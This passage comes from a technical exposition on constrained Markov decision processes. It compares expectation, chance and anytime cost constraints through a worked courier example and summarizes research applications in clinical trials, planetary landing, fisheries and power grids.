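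Each state that the policy visits at a given step has at least one nonzero variable, for the action taken there. If the policy visits every state at every step, this accounts for S·H nonzero variables and leaves at most K. Each of those K is an additional action in some state at some step, so the policy randomizes in at most K state-step pairs. All K additional actions could also fall in one pair, where the policy would choose among K + 1 actions. Unvisited states do not change the result, because their variables are all zero and their flow equations have no nonzero terms, so both drop out of the count.

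For the courier, a corner solution has at most three nonzero variables because there are two flow equations and one cost row. The solution above has three (f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0.2 and s₂ = 0.8). Taking the fast road with probability 0.6 on each trip is also worth 15.2, but this solution has four nonzero variables and randomizes on both trips. It lies midway between (f₁, f₂) = (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), so it is not a corner. The choice of software can affect how much a policy randomizes, because the simplex method moves from corner to corner and stops at one, while an interior-point method may return a solution like (0.6, 0.6) unless it has a final step that moves to a corner.

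Some constraints add no randomization. A cost row with slack at the optimum does not count as an equation, and two rows that limit the same quantity in different units count only once. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a precise version of this for long-run average costs in a process where the agent can get from any state to any other. If the constraints that bind at the optimum span r dimensions, a mixture of r + 1 deterministic policies is enough, even when K is larger.

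### How the bound developed

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved the result for a process that runs forever under one constraint, a limit on the average cost per step. They assumed finitely many states, including one that the process can reach from all the others under every deterministic policy. When the limit binds and some deterministic policy costs strictly less than it, the optimal policy is either deterministic or chooses between two deterministic policies by tossing a biased coin at each step. A note added in proof reports the stronger result that some optimal policy randomizes between two actions in at most one state.

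Beutler and Ross show that the expected cost changes continuously with the bias of the coin. The cost is below the budget at one extreme and above it at the other, so some bias in between meets the budget exactly. They also warn against finding this bias by setting the weighted average of the two policies' costs equal to the budget. That average is the expected cost if the agent draws one of the two policies at the start and keeps to it. If the agent tosses the coin again at every step, it may visit states with different frequencies than under either policy alone, and the weighted average is in general wrong.

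Ross extended the bound to K constraints in *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989). For finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy randomizes in at most K states, and solving a linear program yields such a policy. Ross assumes that, under every deterministic policy, the process eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. Altman's 1999 textbook, which most later papers cite, covers discounted costs. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) derives the finite-horizon bound from Altman's theorems by rewriting a finite run as a discounted process.

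The bound limits the number of states in which a policy randomizes, but not how often it randomizes. In a process without a last step, the agent may keep returning to its one randomizing state, so the policy may randomize infinitely often, as *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) points out. That paper describes an algorithm for optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomization along any single run. For problems that combine several discount factors, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if a feasible policy exists, there is an optimal one that stops randomizing after some step and, before that step, uses at most K more actions in total than a deterministic policy would.

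### Why a price on cost does not give the policy

The other standard method replaces the budget with a Lagrange multiplier λ and solves an ordinary MDP. For the courier, a slow trip is worth 4 and a fast trip 10 − λ. At λ = 5.9, a fast trip is worth 4.1, so the courier always takes the fast road and has an expected cost of 2, above the budget of 1.2. At λ = 6.1, a fast trip is worth 3.9, so the courier never takes the fast road, incurs no cost and earns a reward of only 8. At λ = 6, both trips are worth 4.

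The tie price does give the right value. As with paths A and B, every price gives a bound on what the budget allows. Here the upper bound on the value is

2 · max(4, 10 − λ) + 1.2λ.

This equals 20 − 0.8λ for λ below 6 and 8 + 1.2λ for λ above 6. Its minimum is 15.2, at λ = 6. But at λ = 6 all of the courier's policies have the same adjusted value, 8, because each unit of expected cost brings exactly 6 units of reward. The optimal policies therefore include always slow, always fast and the policy the planner wants.

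*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the idea that the correct multiplier reduces a constrained MDP to an ordinary one "seriously flawed". A planner given the correct multiplier could return a deterministic policy even when all such policies are suboptimal under the constraint. Similarly, a learning algorithm that keeps adjusting the multiplier can alternate between policies that tie at its correct value.

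To select the right policy, the planner needs a second condition. Beutler and Ross prove that a policy π is optimal if it has the highest adjusted value at some λ ≥ 0 and its expected cost is exactly B. Compare it with any other policy π′ that stays within the budget. Since π has the highest adjusted value,

V(π) − λB ≥ V(π′) − λ·C(π′), and so V(π) ≥ V(π′) + λ·(B − C(π′)) ≥ V(π′).

The last step holds because the expected cost of π′ is at most B. A planner can therefore search for the price at which the expected cost jumps across the budget, take one optimal policy from each side of the jump, and mix them so that the expected cost equals the budget. The courier chooses the always-fast policy with probability 0.6 and the always-slow policy otherwise. The expected cost is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the value is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 8 = 15.2.

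This approach is useful when the full linear program is too big to write down. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, study a decision-maker who advances one of several random processes at a time while the others stand still. Ten processes with ten states each have 10^10 joint states, but without constraints a priority ranking of the 100 individual states is optimal. With W constraints, an optimal policy picks one of W + 1 such rankings at random at the start, each optimal for a particular set of Lagrange multipliers for the constraints.

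Column generation computes the best random choice among policies by alternating between a small linear program and an unconstrained problem. The linear program finds the best mixture of the policies collected so far and a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. The planner then solves the unconstrained problem, using the multipliers as penalties on the constrained quantities, and adds the resulting policy if it improves on the mixture. Suppose the courier starts with only the always-slow policy. The budget does not bind, so the multiplier is 0 and the unconstrained problem yields the always-fast policy. The best mixture of the two gives always-fast a probability of 0.6 and sets the multiplier to 6. No policy improves on the mixture at that multiplier, so the procedure stops with the optimal value of 15.2.

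### What an expectation constraint guarantees

If the courier's budget is raised to 2, the policy of always choosing fast, worth 20, becomes feasible and optimal, even though one run in four costs 4, twice the budget.

If the model is accurate, the constraint makes the average cost over many runs unlikely to exceed the budget by much. The total cost of one always-fast run has a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41). Over 100 independent runs, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of that, so the average will be between about 1.7 and 2.3 roughly 95% of the time. A delivery company that pays for 100 runs from one account can plan with these figures. The guarantee for a single run is weak. When costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of spending at least k times the budget by 1/k. With k = 2, this allows up to half of all runs to cost 4 or more.

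Policies that are equally good under an expectation constraint can also carry very different risks. All four policies below have a value of 15.2 and an expected cost of 1.2.

| Policy | Probability that total cost is 4 |
|---|---|
| Fast first; if that cost nothing, fast again with probability 0.4, otherwise slow | 0 |
| Fast first, then fast with probability 0.2 whatever the first cost | 5% |
| Fast with probability 0.6 on each trip, independently | 9% |
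| Always fast with probability 0.6, otherwise always slow | 15% |

The first two policies have the same occupancy measure, f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.2, and the last two share f₁ = f₂ = 0.6. The linear program's variables give how often the courier takes each road on each trip, but not whether a second fast trip tends to follow an expensive first one. A planner who cares about this dependence needs the augmented state.

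### Randomizing by design in clinical trials

Medical researchers already assign patients to treatments at random, because this makes the treatment groups comparable and protects the results against changes over time. In a trial with equal allocation, however, half the patients may get the worse treatment. A response-adaptive trial shifts the allocation as results come in, but this may weaken the statistical conclusions. Baas and colleagues model such a trial as a constrained MDP in which the reward is the expected number of successful treatments.

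The trials compare two treatments whose outcomes are success or failure. The state records the number of patients and successes for each treatment. One constraint limits the type I error, the probability of declaring a difference when the treatments are equally good. The other sets a minimum power, the probability of detecting a difference. Both constrain the expectation of a quantity that is 1 if the final statistical test reports a difference and 0 otherwise.

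The occupancy program requires a single set of transition probabilities, but the objective and the constraints use different assumptions about the success rates. The type I error constraint, for example, assumes that the two rates are equal. Baas and colleagues solve this by showing that the probability of reaching a state is the product of two factors, one that depends only on the policy and one that depends only on the assumed success rates. The planner can then compute a constraint under the objective's probabilities by multiplying each state's contribution by the second factor under the constraint's assumed rates, divided by the same factor under the objective's.

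With two constraints, some optimal policy randomizes its action in at most two states. A trial with 75 patients has about 1.5 million possible states, so the randomization from the constraints is far too rare to serve the usual purposes of randomizing patients. Baas and colleagues therefore also require that each patient have at least a 5% chance of receiving either treatment. The two-state bound then applies to states where the allocation probability is strictly between 5% and 95%.

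They compare their method with constrained randomized dynamic programming (CRDP), an earlier method that gives each patient at least a 10% chance of receiving each treatment and penalizes trials in which either group gets less than 15% of the patients. They average the expected number of successes over uniformly distributed success rates.

| Patients | Limit on average type I error | Minimum average power | Expected successes, constrained MDP | Expected successes, CRDP |
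|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 60% | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| 200 | 7% | 77% | 128 | 122 |

Equal allocation would average 37.5 and 100 successes under the same assumptions, so both adaptive methods achieve most of the possible gain. The difference between them is harder to interpret because they require different amounts of randomization. A planner who knew the better treatment from the start would average at most 48.75 successes among 75 patients with a 5% minimum, and at most 47.5 with a 10% minimum. That difference of 1.25 is most of the 1.6-success difference between the two methods in the smaller trial.

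The constrained method also estimates the treatment effect less accurately than CRDP. When Baas and colleagues added limits on the estimation error, based on CRDP's own error, the expected successes fell to 45.4 and 123, almost the same as CRDP's. The published version, *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2025), likewise reports a substantial advantage in treatment outcomes only when the constraints cover type I error and power alone. When they also cover estimation error, it reports stronger control of type I error and otherwise similar performance.

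Solving the full linear program takes a lot of computation for trials of this size, so the team searched for the best multipliers and solved an unconstrained problem at each step. When the policy violated a constraint, they raised that constraint's multiplier in 1% steps until the policy was feasible. For the courier, raising the multiplier just above the tie lowers the value from 15.2 to 8. For the trials in the table, the loss was at most about 0.013% of the optimal value, presumably because a small change in the multiplier alters the allocation in only a few of the many states. The computation took 7 seconds for 75 patients and about 5 minutes for 200.

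The type I error constraint limits the error averaged over possible success rates, so the error at a particular rate can exceed the limit. Baas and colleagues ran the final test at a significance level of 10% but set the limits on the average error lower, at 5% and 7%, after trying several values. When they removed the 5% minimum chance of assigning each treatment, patients did better on average and the type I error and power stayed under control, but the estimates of the treatment effect became less accurate.

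## Computing a policy under a chance constraint

Two of the courier's policies worth 15.2 under an expected-cost budget of 1.2 match each other in how often they take each road on each trip, but the total cost reaches 4 in 5% of runs under one and never under the other. A planner with a chance constraint therefore has to track the cost accumulated so far in each run. Once the state includes this running total, the same linear program works again.

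### Putting the running total in the state

Xu and Mannor replace each state s with pairs (s, C), where C is the total cost so far. If the original model moves from s to s′ at cost c, the new model moves from (s, C) to (s′, C + c) with the same probability. When the run ends, the new model sets the signal Z from the hull argument to 1 if the total cost is over budget and to 0 otherwise, so the chance constraint becomes an expectation constraint on Z. The planner writes the flow equations for the augmented states and adds one row for this constraint.

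In Xu and Mannor's version, the planner maximizes the expected total reward while requiring the total reward to reach a target with at least a given probability. When reward and cost are separate, the planner needs to add only the accumulated cost to the state, because expected reward can be summed step by step without tracking past rewards.

For the courier, let the budget be 2 and the allowed risk 10%. The first trip starts with nothing spent, and the second starts with either 0 or 2 spent. Write f₁ and s₁ for the probabilities of taking the fast and slow roads on the first trip. Write f₂(C) and s₂(C) for the probabilities that the courier starts the second trip with C spent and takes the fast or the slow road. The flow equations are

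s₁ + f₁ = 1,

s₂(0) + f₂(0) = s₁ + f₁/2,

s₂(2) + f₂(2) = f₁/2.

The total exceeds 2 only if the courier has already spent 2, takes the fast road again and pays again. The risk row is therefore f₂(2)/2 ≤ 0.1.

The best solution has f₁ = 1, f₂(0) = 0.5, f₂(2) = 0.2 and s₂(2) = 0.3, and its value is 10 × 1.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 18.2. The courier follows the cautious policy, except that after a first cost of 2 it takes the fast road with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. This policy has the same value as the best mixture and randomizes in only one augmented state, consistent with the bound for one constraint.

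Memory and randomization both contribute to this result. The table gives the highest value the courier can reach with each combination.

| | Ignores the first cost | Remembers the first cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 14 | 17 |
| Randomized | 16.4 | 18.2 |

The figure of 16.4 is the highest value a courier can reach if it ignores the first cost. Such a courier overspends in a quarter of the runs with two fast trips, so it may take two fast trips in at most 40% of runs. The average number of fast trips is the probability of at least one plus the probability of two, which is at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and 8 + 6 × 1.4 = 16.4. Taking the fast road first and then again with probability 0.4 reaches this value. Randomizing adds 2.4 for a courier without memory but only 1.2 for one that remembers, so memory and randomization partly substitute for each other.

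### In what sense the constraint is nonconvex

A set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members, and optimizing over a convex set is usually much easier. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, call chance constraints nonconvex. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, list a nonconvex feasible region among the obstacles to using them. In the courier example, however, the chance constraint was a single linear constraint.

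Both descriptions are right, but they refer to different variables. Suppose the courier ignores the first cost and takes the fast road with probability p on the first trip and, independently, q on the second. The courier's risk is pq/4, so the limit is pq ≤ 0.4. The pairs (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) are both at this limit. The pair halfway between them, (0.7, 0.7), has a product of 0.49 and a risk of 12.25%, which is above the 10% allowed. The set of allowed action probabilities is therefore not convex.

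Tossing a coin at the start to choose between the policies (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) keeps the risk at 10%, but averaging their probabilities trip by trip breaks the limit. Averaging their occupancy measures in the augmented problem corresponds to the coin toss, because the occupancy measure of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of the policies' occupancy measures.

The planner needs both the augmented state and the occupancy variables. If it uses the augmented state but keeps action probabilities as variables, the courier's risk is still a product: one quarter times the probability of going fast first times the probability of going fast again after a cost of 2. If it uses occupancy variables for the original state alone, no formula in those variables gives the risk, because in the opening example the same values are consistent with a risk of 0 or of 5%. The nonconvexity remains a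 difficulty for methods that adjust action probabilities directly and for planners that allow only deterministic policies.

### How large the augmented problem becomes

With T steps and whole-number rewards between −K and K, the running total can take up to 2TK + 1 values, and the augmented model needs a copy of every state for each value. Xu and Mannor's method therefore runs in time polynomial in T, K and the numbers of states and actions. It is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time grows polynomially with the size of the numbers in the problem, but not with the number of digits needed to write them. For example, switching from euros to cents adds only two digits to each amount but multiplies the number of possible totals by about a hundred.

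Two shortcuts reduce the number of pairs of state and total cost. If costs cannot be negative, all totals above the budget can share one entry, since a run that is over budget stays over. A planner can also skip totals that cannot occur. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, pair each state with the unused part of the budget and search only the pairs reachable from the start. In their example, with 5 states and a budget of 6, the search visits 9 of the 35 pairs. They maximize the probability of staying within budget, but the linear program could use the same pairs.

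A slower variant works upward from small budgets and produces a policy for every budget up to the initial one, which helps if the deadline changes during the run.

Fractional costs or rewards have to be rounded. Xu and Mannor round each reward down to a multiple of ε/T, which lowers the total over T steps by at most ε. A policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a target V under the rounded rewards reaches V at least as often as any policy reaches V + ε. This bounds the error in the target but not in the probability, which can change a great deal even for a small ε if many runs end almost exactly on the target.

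Each additional budget multiplies the size of the problem. Three separate chance constraints, each with whole-number totals from 0 to 100, give about a million combinations of totals for every original state.

### The knapsack problem inside a chance constraint

Xu and Mannor show that the growth with the size of the numbers is hard to avoid. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time method. Their proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether, given n items with values vᵢ and weights wᵢ, some selection is worth at least V and weighs at most W.

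The reduction from knapsack uses an MDP with one state per item. The agent can skip item i or take it and earn vᵢ. After taking it, the agent moves on to the next item with probability 1/2^(wᵢ) and otherwise lands in a bad state, where the penalty exceeds everything it could have earned. The probability of avoiding the bad state is the product of these factors over the items taken, which is 1/2 raised to their total weight. A policy that earns at least V with probability at least 1/2^W therefore exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution, so even deciding whether any policy satisfies a chance constraint is as hard as knapsack.

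The proof has a gap if the MDP's probabilities must be written out in full. Knapsack is hard only when the weights are large numbers, and 1/2^w takes about w binary digits, so the MDP's description can be exponentially longer than the knapsack instance. Lu and Yi avoid this with a reduction that puts the weights into the costs of a chain with no randomness. In each state the agent either takes an item, with its value as reward and its weight as cost, or skips it. The rewards and costs are scaled to cancel the discounting. The total cost of a deterministic policy is then certain, so at any allowed risk below 100% the policy is feasible exactly when its items fit in the knapsack.

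Lu and Yi state their result for deterministic policies, but randomizing does not remove the difficulty. If the items do not all fit, the best randomized policy with an allowed risk of δ takes every item with probability δ and the best legal selection otherwise. Its value is

δ · (value of all items) + (1 − δ) · (value of the best legal selection),

and anyone who can compute this number can work out the best legal selection.

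The same chain is easy to solve under an expectation constraint, because taking an item with probability 0.3 adds 0.3 of its weight to the average. The planner can take items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight until the next one would exceed the budget, then take that one with whatever probability uses up the remainder. Under a chance constraint, each run either stays within the budget or exceeds it, so the planner can't fill the remainder with a fraction of an item.

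### Bounding the average instead

A common way around the larger state is to replace the chance constraint with a limit on expected cost. If costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality gives

P[total cost ≥ k] ≤ E[total cost] / k.

The courier's total exceeds 2 only when it is 4, so keeping the expected cost at or below 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 guarantees a risk of at most 10%. The planner can use the original state, but the best value at that expected cost is 8 + 6 × 0.4 = 10.4, compared with 18.2 for the exact method. A planner who did not know that the next possible total after 2 is 4 would have to use a bound of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which lowers the best value to 9.2.

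The shortcut is safe but excludes far too many policies. It even rules out taking the fast road once, because that policy has an expected cost of 1, although it is worth 14 and can never exceed the budget. The shortcut is so strict because Markov's inequality allows for the worst distribution with a given average, in which every run costs either nothing or just enough to break the limit, and the courier's costs are distributed very differently.

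Lu and Yi measured the loss in two test problems. In one, a battery operator on a standard 14-node model of a power grid must keep the risk of excessive line overload to 15%. The best mixture under the averaged constraint had a return of 4.45525, about 0.2% below the 4.46376 of the best deterministic policy under the real constraint. In the other, an artificial problem with eight decision points, the averaged constraint led to a return of 3.90793, 11% below the best possible deterministic return of 4.40376. The loss depends on the problem, and a planner cannot determine it from the averaged solution alone.

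### Searching for the price of risk

When the linear program is too large to solve directly, the planner can search for the right penalty λ on risk and mix the policies on either side of it, as under an expectation constraint. With a single chance constraint, Ono and colleagues treat this search as root finding. Risk never increases as λ rises, so bisection can find the λ at which risk crosses the limit. On their grid of 100 by 100 cells, finding the mixture took about as long (20.52 seconds) as finding the deterministic policy (20.38 seconds), because both required the same search over λ.

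NASA used limits of this kind for its Mars Exploration Rovers. When deciding on course corrections before atmospheric entry, controllers required a probability of successful landing of at least 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

Ono and colleagues applied the search to a future landing at East Margaritifer, using terrain images from orbit. The spacecraft has three chances to correct its predicted landing point: on entry, during powered descent, and when it detects hazards near the ground. Each correction has a limited range and ends with a random error. The map covers 2 by 2 kilometres at one-metre resolution, which gives four million states per stage. The planner minimizes the expected drive to two scientific targets while keeping the probability of landing on unsafe ground at or below 0.1%.

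| Policy | Probability of failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safer policy | 0.016% | 645.49 |
| Riskier policy | 0.574% | 641.02 |
| Mixture (84.9% safer, 15.1% riskier) | 0.1% | about 644.8 |

The paper gives no unit for the cost, but it is presumably metres of driving. If so, the mixture saves about 0.7 metres, or 0.1%, and makes a failed landing six times as likely. The two policies are equally good if losing a lander is as bad as driving an extra 4.47/0.00558, or about 800, metres. Any mission team that would rather drive that far than lose its lander should prefer the safer policy. A chance constraint doesn't penalize risk below the limit, so the optimal plan takes as much risk as the limit allows for any gain, however small.

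Ono and colleagues report the safer policy as the best deterministic one, but the caveat about their grid example also applies here. A different aiming point might shorten the drive while keeping the risk within 0.1%.

They suggest imagining 1,000 landers, of which 999 must land safely. The planner would send 849 to one site and 151 to the other, without tossing a coin. Even then, the requirement holds only on average. The expected number of losses is one, and if the landings are independent, the probability of losing two or more is about 26%. They concede that, for a single lander, anyone who knows the result of the coin toss may see a plan that breaks the limit.

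### Remembering only whether the run is still safe

Schmid and colleagues study joint chance constraints, which limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, such as an obstacle. They show that one extra bit of memory is enough to handle these constraints. The bit starts at 1 and switches permanently to 0 if the system leaves the safe region. The planner adds a bonus of λ if the bit is still 1 at the end, solves the resulting MDP by working backwards, and uses bisection to find λ.

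Their method also bounds how far the current mixture can be from optimal. If it picks one policy with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the loss is at most

p(1 − p) × (difference between the two prices) × (difference between the two safety probabilities).

Suppose the courier's planner starts with multipliers of 0 and 30. The multiplier 0 yields the always-fast policy and 30 yields the cautious policy, so their mixture is already optimal at 18.2. The bound is still 0.6 × 0.4 × 30 × 0.25 = 1.8, but each bisection step halves it, so it is below 0.000002 after 20 steps.

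Earlier work avoided the extra bit by using Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability of ever being unsafe by the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. The dynamic programming method that Ono and colleagues ran inside their search does this. The sum counts a run three times if it stays unsafe for three steps. Schmid and colleagues describe a case where one policy becomes unsafe at the first of three steps with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe, while another becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. The sums are 0.3 and 0.2, so if the policies cost the same, the planner picks the second, which is twice as likely to become unsafe, whatever the penalty.

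The team compared the two approaches in simulations of a vehicle crossing a plane under random disturbances and of a fishery that must keep its stock above a critical level for 100 steps.

| Problem and required safety | With the extra bit | With Boole's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, obstacle on the way, 90% | cost 7,260 | cost 7,580 |
| Vehicle, cheapest region unsafe, 60% | cost 4,122 | cost 5,822 |
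| Fishery, 75% | catch 130.13 | catch 121.69 |

For the first and last rows, they adjusted the penalty in the Boole version until its true safety matched the requirement. Without this, the fishery problem would have had no solution under Boole's inequality. The gap between the methods is largest when the required safety is low and vanishes when complete safety is attainable, so a designer who needs near-certainty loses little by using Boole's simpler bound.

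Schmid and colleagues themselves call the behavior of the optimal policies controversial. Once the bit is 0, nothing the controller does can affect the constraint, so it minimizes cost alone. The vehicle that has touched the forbidden area carries on through it, and the fishery that has fallen below the critical level catches whatever is left. If the courier had a third trip and its total were already 4, it would take the fast road with probability 1. The controller may also deliberately accept a likely violation when the safe options are expensive, as the courier does in 40% of the runs where its first trip cost 2.

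The version based on Boole's inequality leaves the forbidden area quickly, but in the fishery its policy crashes the stock near the end, because few steps then remain to be penalized. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a joint chance constraint suits tasks that restart from the same point many times and in which one violation makes further violations irrelevant. Overfishing does not fit that description, though a collision may.

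### Certifying risk when the transitions are unknown

So far the planner has known the transition probabilities. Lu and Yi ask how much data the planner needs to find a good policy when it must estimate them. They study infinite-horizon processes with rewards and costs discounted by a factor γ, and assume that the planner can draw sample outcomes for any state and action.

Their tool, the Bellman distributional certificate, is a table of failure probabilities. Let q_h(s, b) be the probability that a policy π will exceed the budget if it is in state s at step h with b left to spend. With a the action that π takes there and c its cost,

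q_h(s, b) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · q_{h+1}(s′, b − c).

At the end, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. If a courier always takes the fast road, q before the second trip is 1/2 with no budget left and 0 with 2 left. Each case has probability 1/2, so the risk at the start is 1/4.

The process never ends, so Lu and Yi cut it off after a long horizon and reserve part of the budget for the discounted costs beyond it. They round the initial budget down and every cost up, so the table can overstate the risk but never understate it. The table can be large, with about 2.8 million entries in their artificial test problem (10 states, 217 steps and 1,281 budget levels). That problem has a special feature, a cost that occurs at most once, which reduces the work to a 14-step calculation.

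When the probabilities are unknown, the learner draws n samples for each state and action and forms the set of all distributions close to the observed frequencies. At every entry of the table, it uses whichever distribution in the set gives the highest risk. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the result is an upper bound on the true risk. This bound holds for all policies at once, including one picked after looking at the data, so the learner doesn't need to correct for the number of candidate policies.

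Let ε be the acceptable loss in value and ρ a safety margin, so that the learner competes with the best policy whose rounded risk is at most δ − ρ. With S states and A actions, the number of samples it needs is, up to constants and logarithms,

S · A · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

The first term is the usual one for learning an unconstrained discounted MDP. The second comes from certifying the risk, and it quadruples when the margin is halved. Lu and Yi prove that no method can improve the dependence on these quantities by more than logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound for deterministic policies grew with the square of the number of states.

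These bounds count samples, not computing time. They assume a planning oracle, which is a solver that finds a nearly best deterministic policy among those that pass the certificate. Lu and Yi's knapsack proof shows that exact planning of this kind is NP-hard, though in the artificial test the learner could check all 256 deterministic policies that ignore the remaining budget. The bounds also assume a fixed limit on how many states can follow any state and action.

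In the experiments, the certificate was conservative when data was scarce. On the artificial problem, with an allowed risk of 13%, it certified no policy at 500 or 1,000 samples per state and action. At 2,000 samples it certified one in 30 of 150 trials, and at 5,000 or more it certified one in every trial. Every certified policy met the true constraint. At 8 million samples the average return was 4.39954, within 0.1% of the best deterministic policy's. The power-grid problem required less data, and 5,000 samples were enough to select the best deterministic policy in the candidate class in all 60 trials.

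Restricting the learner to deterministic policies also lowers the best return it can achieve. In the artificial problem, a numerical search over randomized policies found one that returned 4.50970, 2.4% more than the best deterministic policy, at a risk of exactly 13%. Lu and Yi also tested a learning method that adjusts a randomized policy's action probabilities directly. After 168 million simulated runs, the policy it selected returned 4.29506 at a true risk of 12.6%, less than the best deterministic policy. The theory for this method guarantees only an approximate stationary point, where small changes bring little improvement, and such a point need not be close to the best policy. The learner checked safety separately by testing the selected policy on 602,267 fresh runs. It added a margin of 0.175 percentage points to the observed failure rate and accepted the policy because the sum, 12.8%,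 was below the limit.

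## Computing a policy under an anytime constraint

An anytime constraint, like a chance constraint, requires the planner to track the running total of cost. By the derandomization lemma, the planner can ignore randomized policies. McMahan and Zhu turn the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP by deleting every action that could exceed the budget. The planner can then use the backward recursion for ordinary MDPs and doesn't need the linear program.

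### From the constrained problem to an ordinary one

The planner first lists the pairs (s, C) of a state and a running total that an agent could reach without ever risking the budget. The list for step 1 contains one pair, the starting state with a total of 0. For each pair at step h, the planner keeps the actions whose largest possible cost still fits:

C + (largest possible cost of a in s at step h) ≤ B.

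The planner then adds every pair (s′, C + c) that the remaining actions can lead to to the list for step h + 1. The test ignores probabilities, so the planner deletes an action even if it would exceed the budget only once in a million runs. If each action has finitely many possible costs, the list is finite.

The pairs and the remaining actions form an ordinary MDP, which the planner solves by working backward from the last step. A pair with no remaining action has value −∞.

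For the courier with a budget of 2, the first trip starts with a total of 0, and both roads fit the budget. The second trip starts with a total of 0 or 2. Both roads fit at 0, but at 2 the fast road could raise the total to 4, so the planner deletes it. The second trip is therefore worth 10 at a total of 0 and 4 at a total of 2. On the first trip, the fast road is worth 10 + (10 + 4)/2 = 17 and the slow road is worth 4 + 10 = 14. The deterministic cautious policy is therefore optimal and worth 17, compared with at most 14 for a Markov policy on the original state.

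McMahan and Zhu use two inductions to prove that the method is correct. They show by backward induction that no policy within the budget can earn more than the solution. They then use forward induction to show that an agent following the solution reaches only pairs on the list, and no total on the list exceeds B.

The planner can equally well store the remaining budget, B − C. *Saute RL* (2022) describes a learning method based on this idea and notes that the budget then becomes the starting value of one state variable, so a single policy can work for several budgets.

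### Actions that are safe now but not later

The forward pass checks only one step at a time. Suppose the slow road has a toll of 1 on the second trip. Taking the fast road first passes the test, since it costs at most 2. But a courier who has spent 2 has no safe road left, because the slow road raises the total to 3 and the fast road may raise it to 4.

The backward recursion detects this dead end by assigning the second trip a value of −∞ at a total of 2. The fast road leads there half the time, so starting with it is also worth −∞. The courier must start with the slow road and can then take the fast one, for a value of 14. Dead ends cannot occur if every state always offers an action that is certain to cost 0, such as the slow road in the original example. McMahan and Zhu prove that in that case the forward list contains only pairs that some safe policy reaches.

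Another way to find dead ends is to compute how much budget each action needs. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study processes in which each step causes either one unit of damage or none. For each state and action, they compute the smallest remaining budget k(s, a) with which the agent can take the action and be certain of staying within the limit:

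k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ],

where d(s, a, s′) is 1 if damage is possible on the way to s′ and 0 otherwise. The maximum assumes the worst outcome, and the minimum assumes that the agent then responds as safely as it can. The formula depends on which outcomes are possible but not on their probabilities. In a process without a last step it has many solutions, since adding the same constant to every k gives another one. Castellano and colleagues find the right one by starting with k = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly.

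In the toll example, with the courier's costs in place of damage, starting slow requires a budget of 0 + 1 = 1 and starting fast requires 2 + 1 = 3. A courier with a budget of 2 can therefore rule out the fast road before the first trip without calculating expected rewards.

Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*, earlier used a similar calculation to shorten the search. Their agent's total reward must stay above a floor in every possible outcome. They compute the best reward the agent can guarantee from each state onward, and drop a pair of state and running total if adding that reward to the running total would not bring it above the floor. They also prove that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends on the past only through the running total.

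A test of the method used the road network of San Joaquin County, which has 18,263 nodes, with artificial distributions for the travel times. For one start and destination, limiting the worst case shortened the longest possible journey without lengthening the average one, but for another pair it made the average journey longer.

### One budget, three readings

A budget of 2 leads the courier to a different policy under each constraint.

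| Constraint | Best policy | Value | Average cost | Runs over budget | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Always fast | 20 | 2 | 25% | 4 |
| Chance, at most 10% | Fast first; then fast if the first cost was 0, otherwise fast with probability 0.4 | 18.2 | 1.7 | 10% | 4 |
| Anytime | Cautious | 17 | 1.5 | 0% | 2 |

The courier loses 1.2 units of reward when the allowed risk of exceeding the budget drops from 10% to zero, and 3 units when the anytime constraint replaces the expectation constraint. Only the chance-constrained policy needs to randomize in this example, because always going fast meets the expectation constraint by using exactly the average budget.

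When costs are never negative, any policy that satisfies the anytime constraint also satisfies the other two, so its best value is never higher than theirs. The order of the other two depends on the budget. At a budget of 0, the expectation constraint rules out the fast road, leaving a value of 8. Under the 10% chance constraint, the courier can still follow the reverse of the cautious policy with probability 0.2, taking the fast road first and again only if the first trip cost 2. Half of those runs, or 10% of all runs, go over budget, and the value is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 17 = 9.8.

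### Why the other constraints are poor substitutes

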